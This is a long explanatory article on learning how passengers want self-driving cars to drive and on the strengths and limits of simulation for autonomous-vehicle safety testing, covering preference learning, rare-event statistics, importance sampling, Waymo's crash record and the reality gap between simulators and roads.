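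Ten people answered 150 questions about a car seen from above in a simple two-dimensional simulator. From their answers, the software learned how much weight each person gave to staying in the lane, keeping up speed, pointing straight ahead and avoiding collisions. Seventy answers were enough for the software to steer sensibly in the test scenario, and the weights were very similar for most participants.

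Two did not. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second considered some of the collisions near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that these weights may correspond to a more aggressive driving style.

The simulator's display may be another explanation. It shows a collision from above as two small shapes touching, with no noise, damage or injury, and the second person's answers suggest that it wasn't always clear whether they had touched. Leaving the road may have looked like the more obvious mistake. The software also chose its drives from half a million random combinations of steering and speed, so some questions may have had only bad options. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would be rash to conclude that the first person wants a real car to hit other vehicles.

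### Adjusting a copy of the driver

People's own driving is a poor guide to how they want to be driven, but it can still be a useful starting point. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) copied each person's driving style and then made the copy more or less aggressive. They ran two studies in a moving-base simulator built on CARLA.

In the first study, 30 people drove for ten minutes on a two-lane highway with light traffic, overtaking when they chose. Four were professional drivers, who also demonstrated aggressive and cautious styles. A neural network learned to summarize each style in three numbers, from which it could predict the driver's speed, following distance and timing of lane changes. It also learned to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. From this, the researchers learned how to change the three numbers to make a style more aggressive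 while leaving other habits, such as the time spent in the left lane, mostly unchanged.

In the second study, 24 other people drove the same highway and then rode as passengers in four versions of the automated car. One version copied their own driving. Another was 15 points more aggressive than the copy on the questionnaire's 11-to-55 scale, and a third was 15 points more cautious. The fourth was as aggressive as the copy but differed in other ways. The copy matched people's speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81% accuracy. Participants rated the aggressive version as more aggressive than the copy and the cautious version as less aggressive.

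More than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. A car that always drove somewhat more gently than its owner would therefore suit some people badly, even if it was right on average. Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version, and people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. The second result contradicts some earlier research. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and so many possible correlations, a few would probably turn up by chance.

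The simulator may also have affected the driving styles, because drivers risked neither a fine nor a real crash. Those at the most aggressive end averaged 79 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit.

For the lane change behind the stopped vehicle, MAVERIC learns when a person would move over but not how sharply, because a separate controller carried out every lane change along a smooth curve, whatever the person's style. The system also doesn't work out how far to adjust the copied style for a given passenger, which Schrum and colleagues leave to future work. Comparisons could show how far, since the passenger would only have to choose between more and less aggressive versions of a style.

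### Styles that passengers can change during the drive

Driving software usually learns to maximise a reward function that gives fixed weights to goals such as speed and comfort, so changing the weights means training it again. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, avoid retraining by making the weights an input, alongside the camera image and the car's speed. They trained the software in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a new random mix of weights for speed, comfort, aggressiveness and efficiency on each drive. The trained software can therefore respond to a new mix in the middle of a drive.

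On one turn at a junction, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² when all the weight was on aggressiveness and at 0.9 m/s² when it was all on comfort. Across 480 test drives, more weight on comfort also made changes in acceleration less abrupt. But the software drove poorly, completing 57% of its routes on average with a driving score of 42 out of 100, even though it did not have to obey traffic lights.

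No passengers took part, and engineers decided what each word meant. "Comfort", for example, was a fixed set of penalties for sudden changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration. Someone who turned up the comfort weight would get the engineers' idea of comfort, which might not be their own.

Adjustable weights could still limit the harm from a biased simulator. A passenger whose car had learned the weight of 0.4 would find the real lane changes too brisk and could turn the setting down. But some people won't notice the problem or won't bother to correct it.

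Muslimani and colleagues taught software three styles in *Gran Turismo 7*, a racing game with detailed car physics. For each style, the software learned only the one or two most relevant weights. For the aggressive style, it learned a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. For the timid one, it learned no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. The aggressive cars tried to overtake more often than the timid ones and finished in better positions, but they also hit other cars and left the track more often. The method therefore turns comparisons into a recognisable driving style. However, the researchers made these comparisons by ranking the fast drives by lap time and the others by measures such as collisions and overtaking, rather than by asking people what they liked.

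### Who picks the features?

Software that learns weights can learn preferences only about the features an engineer has chosen. None of the four features in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study measures sideways acceleration or time spent waiting, so a passenger's answers could not have shown how the passenger trades one against the other.

A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose a passenger doesn't mind acceleration but dislikes it when the car cuts in close in front of a van. If every brisk lane change they see also cuts in close, and the software has no feature for the gap, it will penalize acceleration instead and drive too gently on an empty road.

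Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each and used a small neural network to find an extra feature from patterns in the answers that four hand-picked features had missed. On 75 new questions, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. The best drive was almost the same for nearly everyone when the software used only the hand-picked features, as in the 2017 study by Sadigh and colleagues, but it varied more between people when the extra feature was added. Some of the apparent agreement between people in the early studies may therefore have been due to the short list of features.

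This is a good but incomplete reply to the criticism. The network received the car's position, heading and speed and its distance from the other car. It could combine these in new ways, but it had no measurement of the sideways push, and the participants had not felt it. Learned features are also harder to check. An engineer can ask whether a weight of 0.4 on acceleration is plausible, but this is much harder when the preference is spread across a hundred artificial neurons.

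### People who contradict themselves

The logistic model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make them more often when two drives have similar scores, that one mistake doesn't affect the next, and that the weights stay the same throughout. These assumptions don't hold for someone who gets bored after 80 questions or comes to like brisk driving partway through.

One reply is to ask questions that people can answer more reliably. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes software that asks which of two drives a person prefers and which feature mattered most. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated a consistency factor that multiplies the difference in score between the drives. It was 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the extra question. At those values, a person would choose the better of two drives half a point apart 69% of the time with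 ordinary comparisons and 94% of the time with the extra question. The extra question may not explain the whole improvement, because the software that asked it also picked pairs that differed in fewer ways. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type and compared the resulting drives. They chose the one learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

The same researchers tried letting people say "I don't know" when asked which feature mattered. In simulated tests, this led to more accurate weights than forcing an answer. Surprisingly, the results got worse if the software tried to predict when people would say "I don't know".

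Muslimani and colleagues instead limited how much a surprising answer can change the weights. In the usual method, an answer that strongly contradicts the current weights changes them a lot, so a few odd answers can cancel out many ordinary ones. In the racing game, the usual method gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5, while theirs gave it 7.0. The average best lap was 271 seconds with their method and 278 with the usual one. They also proved that, in an idealised version of their method, wrong answers do not change which weights come out best, as long as fewer than half of the answers to each question are wrong.

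That condition fails in the simulator that conveys 40% of the acceleration. The passenger prefers the gentle lane change but picks the brisk one 67% of the time, so most of the answers are wrong. A method that discounts unusual answers would discount the correct ones.

### Programs in place of people

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from tests in which a program stands in for the person. Researchers give the program a set of weights hidden from the learning software, have it answer the questions, and check whether the software recovers the weights. In five of Bıyık and Sadigh's six simulated tasks, including driving, the program never made a mistake in its answers. These tests can't show that people have stable weights or that the features describe what people care about, because the researchers built both assumptions into the program.

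Programs that stand in for people are still useful because researchers know their true weights, which nobody knows for a real person. Researchers can also vary one flaw at a time. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* reports tests with perfect answers, with errors at the rate measured in real people, and with errors at a different rate from the one the software assumed. Myers and colleagues also began with a program, then repeated their driving test online with people, who preferred the questions and driving produced by their method to those of simpler methods.

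But human participants can miss an error that comes from the simulator. Suppose the software has learned the weight of 0.4 and the researchers invite the passenger back to judge the result in the same simulator. The car makes the brisk lane change, the passenger prefers it to the gentle one two times in three, and the researchers report that the method works. They could have exposed the problem by using a program in place of the passenger, giving it a weight of 1.0 and having it respond to only 40% of the recorded acceleration. The software would then have settled on 0.4. The researchers would still need people in a real car to find out whether 40% was the right figure.

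## Why safety-critical systems are tested in simulation

Simulator errors are more dangerous in safety testing than in learning what passengers want. A passenger can turn down the setting if a biased simulator has taught the car to change lanes too briskly, but a car wrongly passed as safe may injure or kill someone before the error is found. Developers still rely heavily on simulation to test safety, and the case for doing so rests on four claims: serious failures are rare, real tests put bystanders at risk, every change to the software calls for new evidence, and only a simulation can replay one situation with one thing changed.

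Fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, American roads had about one death for every 92 million miles driven. A test car covering 100,000 miles a year would take about 900 years to drive that far, so a year without a death is almost no evidence of whether the car kills people less often than human drivers do.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a road test exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find. Those people, such as the driver of a van behind the test car, have not agreed to take part in an experiment. A car as safe as a human driver would add no danger, since people drive those miles anyway, but before the test nobody knows whether the car is that safe. Test tracks with dummies avoid the problem, but only for a few planned encounters.

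The claim about software is slightly overstated, since some changes, such as a new colour on the passenger's screen, don't need safety testing. Changes to the driving software do, because retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody intended. For example, the extra training that raised Qwen-Drive's open-loop score also quadrupled its collisions in closed loop. A developer who relied on evidence about the old version would have missed this increase.

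Replay is most useful for finding causes. Suppose a self-driving car moves over to pass a stopped vehicle, and a van behind the car has to brake hard. The developer may want to know whether the car would have waited if the van had been five metres closer or the road had been wet. The developer can't repeat the event exactly on a public road, but can run it again in a simulator with only the gap changed, then with only the road surface changed. A test track comes fairly close to this, but is slower. Some simulators are less suitable because they give different results when they run the same test twice.

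Together, the four claims show that developers need evidence from something besides road tests. A simulator can provide it only if its results also hold on the road, which the four claims don't establish.

### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation regulators approve simulators for particular uses. American airlines could at first use simulators only to supplement training in the aircraft, but in 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration began to let simulators replace part of that training, and in some cases all of it. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2006) that the share depends on the simulator's qualification level. Under the current rules, in the eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), simulators must also stay qualified after their initial approval. Similarly, nuclear reactor operators in the United States complete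 part of their licensing test on a simulator that has to respond as their own plant would.

The comparison supports approving a simulator for one stated use at a time, but it doesn't justify broader conclusions. These simulators test people using a model of a machine, and engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to its controls. A safety test for a self-driving car uses models of people to test the machine, and human behavior, such as how often van drivers speed up to close a gap, is much harder to measure.

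### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a failure in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn). After a clean run of n miles, a tester can rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence if such a run would have had only a 5% chance at that rate:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance, 3/p, is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles.

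Harder questions take far more driving:

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Is the rate 20% lower than for human drivers? | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first two rows assume 95% confidence. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the tester would have to wait for 96 deaths.

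In 2016 these numbers looked out of reach. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone. They recommended simulation among other methods, but warned that some uncertainty would still remain.

### What 271 million miles settle

Google's project became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million in the table. It is more than every figure in the injury column but less than every figure in the deaths column, so Waymo's record can probably settle questions about injury rates but not yet about death rates.

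Waymo's driving record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The human figure is partly an estimate, because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

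An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. We therefore know a good deal about how safe the cars are on these streets.

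There are still too few deaths to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. That makes a lower death rate likely, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo also can't use the 3/p rule, which applies only when there have been no deaths. *Data*, a report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit them. The crash may be weak evidence about the software, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes deaths regardless of who is at fault.

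The record is also weaker evidence about new places. All 271 million miles come from five metropolitan areas, none of which has much snow, while Clubic reports that the service runs in 15 American cities. In Waymo's early record in Austin, the insurers' institute found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but it warned that the sample was small. Waymo's longer record there, 21 million miles, has 84% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different kinds of crash, so they don't strictly conflict, but anyone who had judged the cars' safety in Austin by the early figure could have been badly wrong.

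Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how hard it is to draw firm conclusions from past miles when the cars and their software keep changing. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. By a rough calculation, the company would need about 13 million miles on the new version to have about an 80% chance of noticing. Its fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months this year, so that would take less than four weeks. If the update doubled only the rate of serious crashes, the same test would need about 800 million miles, or four years at that pace, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

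### Making rare failures common

Simulated miles cost little, but rare failures are still hard to measure in a simulator. When failures occur at random, the typical relative error in an estimate of their rate is about one divided by the square root of the number observed. Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, observing 100 failures would take about 100 million runs.

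Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are in real traffic, then counts each resulting failure as less than one. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is

sum of the weights of all runs that end in failure / number of runs

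Suppose the car is changing lanes and the van behind suddenly speeds up to close the gap. In the traffic data this happens in one lane change in 100,000. When it does, the car fails to pull back in one case out of ten and hits the van. The true crash rate is then one in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

The tester sets the simulator so that the van speeds up in one run out of ten. The car now crashes about once in a hundred runs, so 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1, or one ten-thousandth. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the right answer of about one in a million. The typical error is still 10%, but the test takes a ten-thousandth of the work.

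The method gives the right answer on average only if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. Having the van speed up every time would reduce the testing further, but the test would then miss any crash that happens when the van behaves normally.

The calculated crash rate also depends on the traffic data. If vans really speed up in one lane change out of 20,000, the true crash rate is five in a million, but the calculation still gives one in a million. The simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because the car and the van behave as before. More runs would only narrow the range around the wrong rate, just as more comparisons in a biased simulator narrow the range around the wrong preference.

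Uneven weights can also make the estimate depend heavily on a few crashes. Suppose 99 of the 100 crashes happen in situations that the tester made 10,000 times more common, so each has a weight of one ten-thousandth. The last happens in a situation that the tester made only 100 times more common, so it has a weight of one hundredth. That crash supplies half of the estimate, and a repeat of the test without it would give about half the answer. Long drives make such differences likely, because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios at every moment. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 moments, the product is nearly 14,000. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes this as a severe practical obstacle and says that it has limited many methods to short scenes with few other vehicles.

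### Teaching the traffic when to misbehave

Feng, Sun and colleagues got round this obstacle in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by changing the traffic only at critical moments, when something dangerous could happen in the next second. At all other moments, which make up most of a drive, the surrounding cars behave as they do in recordings of real traffic. The ratio at those moments is 1, so they don't affect the weight. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the chance that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

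Such a network is also hard to train because crashes are rare. It learns by trial and error, and almost none of its trials contain information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and tried to make the test car crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

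They then counted how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
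| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, drove among virtual cars on an empty track in Michigan. These speed-ups are the most impressive but rest on the least direct comparison. The 25 million laps must be a calculated figure, because nobody drove the Lincoln round a track that many times. The figures also leave out the simulation needed to train the network.

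The two-lane highway is better evidence because Feng and colleagues also ran the slower, ordinary tests. In 234 million ordinary tests, the simulated car crashed about once in six million. In 3.15 million tests with trained traffic, it crashed about once in 300. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type and severity of crash. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without further training, and testing was again about a thousand times faster, which is useful to a developer who changes the software every few weeks.

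Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of testing in the team's own model of ordinary traffic. This does not show that the model matches real traffic. They built it from large sets of driving data but simplified parts of it. For example, every lane change by a surrounding car takes one second, whereas the Apollo planner took at least two and a half seconds even at its fastest settings. Such fast lane changes give the software under test less time to react, so the estimated crash rate could be too high. The tests also covered only road layout and moving vehicles, not weather.

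Later research has addressed narrower problems. One is that testers have to decide which moves are dangerous before they know how the new car drives, so they use a stand-in model of it. If the real car has different weaknesses, the test concentrates on the wrong situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins, adjusts the mix to suit the car under test, and tries this method on overtaking. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this line of work as a reason to map the risk around a car continuously, so that learning software gets guidance long before a crash. Both approaches still depend on assumptions about how often different traffic situations occur.

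### Has real driving made simulation secondary?

Real driving doesn't depend on an assumption about how often vans close gaps. That gives some support to the objection that simulation was a stopgap for companies that hadn't driven enough miles. Waymo has now driven a great many, and it writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive fully autonomously.

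Yet the same article describes testing every improvement in a simulator before it reaches the road. Waymo also says that it decides whether each software release is safe enough before releasing it, and uses its crash record afterwards to check its methods rather than to make that decision. A new company has no crash record to consult. Even with a record, Waymo might learn only after four weeks of driving that an update had doubled injury crashes, and by then its cars would have had about nine more of them than with the old version.

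A contributor to a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, objects that developers know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road. How much safe driving can prove depends heavily on how confident the developer had reason to be beforehand. Suppose a car must kill people either at the same rate as human drivers or at a tenth of that rate. After 100 million miles without a death, a developer who started with 50% confidence in the lower rate can raise it to 73%, while one who started with 90% can raise it to 96%. The initial confidence must come from sources such as the car's design, track tests and simulation. If it comes from a simulator that overstates the car's safety, the final figure will also be too high.

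Simulation is now secondary to real mileage for judging whether cars like Waymo's have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they have driven. But it is still hard to replace for deciding whether to release next month's software.

Waymo's trouble on freeways shows how much simulation tests and crash statistics can miss. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several had driven into construction zones. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closure meant to protect workers, revealing that a fault remained. If the corrections went through the simulator, as Waymo's account of its process implies, the tests there missed this fault. The crash statistics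 did not reveal it either, because they compare driving on surface streets and the November incidents involved no collision.

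## How simulated safety tests go wrong

If the simulated world is easier than the road, software can pass tests that it would fail in a real car, which gives developers false confidence. It can also fail tests that it would pass in a real car, because the simulated world is harder than the road or contains flaws that no road has. These false alarms can lead engineers to spend weeks fixing a problem that exists only in the simulator.

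Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 lane changes in a simulator and on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 970 | 10 |
| Fails in the simulator | 15 | 5 |

The simulator misses 10 of the 15 failures that occur on the track, and 15 of the 20 failures it reports are false alarms. These errors are not apparent from the overall figures, because the simulator's result is correct 97.5% of the time and its total number of failures is close to the track's. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full table of correct and incorrect results, and to separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark.

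A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the test requires the car to stay at least a metre from the van, raising that to a metre and a half in the simulator will catch some of the ten missed failures but cause more false alarms. A stricter pass mark only catches failures where the simulated car came close to failing. If the simulated sensors detect the van perfectly and the real ones miss it, the simulated car may clear the van by three metres and still pass.

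### Where the gap comes from

The reality gap has four main sources: the sensors, the car's own motion, other road users, and situations that nobody thought to include.

Sensors are hard to imitate because their errors depend on details such as the size of raindrops. Even test sites that spray real water at real sensors have trouble getting these details right. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German site, where a setting of 50 mm of rain an hour produced about 31 mm. Software that passed at that setting had therefore been tested only in the lighter rain. At a French site, a setting of 175 mm an hour produced 139 mm. The rain can also be heavier in some spots than in others. In one experiment, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) picked up less of a target as the rain setting rose,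 then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. This was probably because the site had changed its nozzles, which changed the drops.

Errors in the simulated car's motion matter more at high speed. Suppose the simulated tyres let the car brake at 0.8 times gravity, but the real tyres allow only 0.7 on that road. From 100 km/h, the simulated car stops in about 49 metres and the real one needs 56. If the simulated car stops just short of a stationary van, the real car hits it at about 35 km/h. With ten metres more room, both cars stop in time, so the error doesn't affect whether the car crashes.

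The behavior of other road users can make a test too easy or too hard. If every simulated van brakes for a car that cuts in, even a very aggressive lane change will succeed.

*From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many situations simulated tests could leave out. One map in CARLA has 372 places where a vehicle can start. With only five vehicles around the car under test, there are about 2.5 million billion possible starting layouts, even without varying the speeds or adding pedestrians. Trying them all would take about 80,000 years at a thousand tests a second.

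Liang and colleagues wrote a program that learns from earlier runs which layouts tend to cause safety violations. It makes new layouts more dangerous, but also varies them so that they don't all lead to the same crash. In tests on Apollo, Autoware and a third driving system, it raised the rate of safety violations by up to 28% compared with earlier methods. Such a search can only find new combinations of things the simulator already contains, so it can't show what a car does in a flooded street if the simulator has no water.

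### What researchers measure

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped the research on this gap. They started with 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies, of which 76% try to reduce the gap rather than only measure it. The most studied topic is the realism of test scenes and other road users (109 studies), followed by sensing (105). Only 37 studies address the car's own motion.

A review of 235 studies sorted their main measurements into four families: what the sensors pick up, how the software drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as crashes. Only 61 of the studies report measures from more than one family, and only three report all four. This matters because a difference in the images can change a test verdict only if it first changes how the software drives, and researchers have to demonstrate each step.

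Making a simulator look more like reality doesn't show that its safety tests would give the same results as real ones. A more realistic sky could bring half of every image closer to reality without affecting how the car drives. If the brake lights of a simulated van ahead come on a tenth of a second late, the images barely change, but at 100 km/h the car travels almost three metres in that time. Comparing several simulators doesn't show that their results match reality either, since they may share the same error.

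The other 174 studies aren't necessarily poor, since someone who builds a better model of radar may have no reason to count crashes. A study can also report all four families without showing how they are connected. The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work, and companies may have better evidence that they haven't published in journals.

### A small car in four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) examined how simulation differs from reality, from the sensor data to the test results. They used a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor with a five-metre range, and built virtual copies of the car and its indoor tracks. The car had to stay in its lane and steer around stationary obstacles.

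In pure simulation, everything was virtual. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a tracking system followed the real car as it moved across the floor, but the software received only sensor data simulated for the car's position. In mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. In the last mode, the obstacles were real too.

The researchers tested two kinds of driving software. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate parts for finding obstacles in the depth data, planning a path around them, and making the car follow that path. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

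| Track and software | Real driving | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy track, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder track, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder track, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
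| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

A developer who tested only on the easy track would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. On the harder track, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the simulator produced false alarms for the camera software and false confidence for the modular software. In the new room, which had a more cluttered background, it produced false confidence for the camera software. The simulator was therefore too hard for the camera software in one place and too easy in another, and no single correction could fix both.

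Errors in sensing affected the results more than errors in the car's motion. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Using the real car removed that error, but the camera software still failed all five runs on the harder track, and it stopped failing only when it received real images. For the modular software, the researchers bypassed sensing by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

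The samples are small. If the type of test made no difference, a split as uneven as five failures against none would occur in about one in 126 experiments. The figure is about one in 13 for four failures in eight runs against none in eight, and one in 10 for three against none. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the camera software's result on the harder track. It is weaker for the two cases of false confidence, although the test with exact positions supports the case involving the modular software.

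Mixed reality matched real driving in every row, which is not very surprising because only the obstacles were virtual. But the developer still needs a real car and a physical copy of every place to be tested, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to simulate.

Testing with a small indoor car also leaves much unexamined. In the researchers' motion tests, the car averaged about 0.6 metres a second, slower than walking pace. At that speed its tyres barely slip, and it travels only a few centimetres further if a decision comes late. Motion could therefore matter far more for a full-size car braking on a wet motorway. The obstacles never moved, so the experiment can't show what happens when simulated drivers behave wrongly. There was also no rain or low sun. The researchers say their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the effect of sensing. They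 expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily of the same size.

### Traffic that learns from recordings

Simulated road users can follow rules an engineer wrote, such as "brake if the gap is under ten metres", or a model can learn their behaviour from recordings. A learned traffic model typically takes in the positions and speeds of everyone nearby and predicts what each will do next. The simulator moves them accordingly, and the model predicts again. The model also takes the car under test into account, so a simulated van can respond to it. Some models learn by copying recorded drivers and others by trial and error, and some researchers also tune them with people's judgments.

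The simplest way to score such a model is to measure how far its predicted paths are from the recorded ones. This can give a good score to behaviour that no driver shows. If half of van drivers brake and half speed up, a model in which every van keeps a steady speed scores at least as well as one that picks between braking and speeding up at random.

A better method is to compare whole patterns of simulated and real traffic. Xia and colleagues describe the standard set by Neural NDE, a learned traffic environment. Its traffic has to match real traffic in the frequency, severity and type of crashes, as well as the number of near misses, speeds, following distances and how drivers yield.

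Crashes and near misses belong on that list because each of the other measures can look right on its own even when the model is wrong. In an invented example, half of all lane changes leave a small gap in front of a van and half leave a large one. Real van drivers speed up in 2% of the small gaps and 38% of the large ones, or 20% overall. In the model, they speed up 20% of the time whatever the gap. The model matches the real gaps and the real overall rate, but its vans speed up into a small gap in 10% of all lane changes, compared with 1% in real traffic, which would cause many false alarms. A count of near misses would probably expose the error.

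Even a model that passes all these checks has learned only from the situations in its recordings. If new driving software hesitates halfway through a lane change in a way that people don't, the recordings may not show how a van driver would react.

### Generated test worlds

Developers can rebuild a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and let the driving software drive through it. The images are good near the path of the original car and get worse further away. NVIDIA, the chip company, gives the example of turning right at a junction where the original car went straight on. The recording may not show what is around the corner. A generative world model, which has learned from a huge amount of video how scenes look and change, fills the gap by making up something plausible.

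*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which NVIDIA presented in June. The driving software chooses a path, and a separate simulation program moves the car along it and updates a plain diagram of the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people. OmniDreams turns the diagram into the next few camera images, using a written description of the weather and light. It also uses its own recent images, so that a red van stays red. The driving software then receives the new images and chooses its next path. NVIDIA trained the system on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries, and the one-camera version produces 68 images a second on a single chip.

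OmniDreams draws the van, but a recording or a separate traffic model controls how the van moves. A van that looks completely real can therefore still behave wrongly.

NVIDIA's developers ran four driving programs through 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in an older simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. Both simulators ranked the programs in the same order by how often they hit something or left the road. That agreement is useful to a developer choosing between versions of the software. But three of the four were the same program with four, two or one cameras, so the order was fairly predictable. The developers also compared OmniDreams with another simulator rather than with real driving, and they counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of its recorded path.

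Generated images are most useful beyond those four metres. The developers also found that as the car moved further from the recorded path, the older simulator's images became much less realistic, while OmniDreams' images lost much less realism. This is good evidence that the images stay convincing, but not that tests using them reach the right verdicts.

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the layout of the road and its users, or the written description of the scene. They can rerun a recorded drive in which the car gave way to test whether it could safely have kept going. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data Waymo's sensors would have recorded on that road.

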